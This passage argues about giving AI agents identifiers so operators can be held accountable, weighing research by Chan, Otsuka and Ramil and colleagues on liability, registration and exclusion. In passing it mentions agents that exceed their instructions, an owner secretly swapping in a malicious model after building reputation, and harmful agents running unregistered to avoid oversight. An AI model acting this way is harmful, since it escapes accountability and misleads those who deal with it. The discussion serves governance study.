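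Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that linking an agent to a person or company discourages misuse, makes others more willing to deal with the agent, and helps courts apply existing law. An identifier could show, for example, on whose behalf an agent signed a contract. They also argue for exclusion, because an agent can do less damage if other parties refuse to deal with it.

One objection is that a valid credential doesn't show what an agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so verifying what an agent is can't guarantee its behaviour. Ramil and colleagues add that an owner can build an agent's reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model.

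The objection is correct that identity doesn't predict what an agent will do, but identity does make it possible to hold somebody responsible afterwards, which gives operators a reason to choose and supervise their agents carefully. Holding them responsible depends on the law. Otsuka and colleagues say that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, whereas Chan and colleagues see existing law as a starting point. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, cover defective software. It is less clear who pays when an agent works as designed but exceeds its instructions.

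A stronger objection is that harmful agents don't have to register. A criminal can run an openly available model on a private computer, where no provider issues an identifier. Even among ordinary organisations, Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

Chan and colleagues compare agent registration to car number plates. A car without plates stands out because almost every other car has them, but an unregistered agent stands out only if most agents at a service are registered and it can't pass as a person using a browser. A bank could meet both conditions on a payment interface reserved for known software, but the public web currently meets neither.

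This fits the cautious advice of Chan and colleagues (2024), who recommend limited trials, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. Services could limit requests from agents without identifiers, but should still let those agents in. This protects people with a legitimate reason not to register, though it may only slow a harmful agent down.

Both sides argue mostly from analogy, and nobody has measured whether agent identifiers reduce harm. Identifiers seem most useful against careless operators whom a court can reach, and least useful against criminals who hide. As more services refuse unregistered agents, exclusion becomes more effective, but a wrongful revocation also does more damage because it leaves the agent with fewer services it can use. This is a reason to require identifiers for moving money well before requiring them for reading a public web page.
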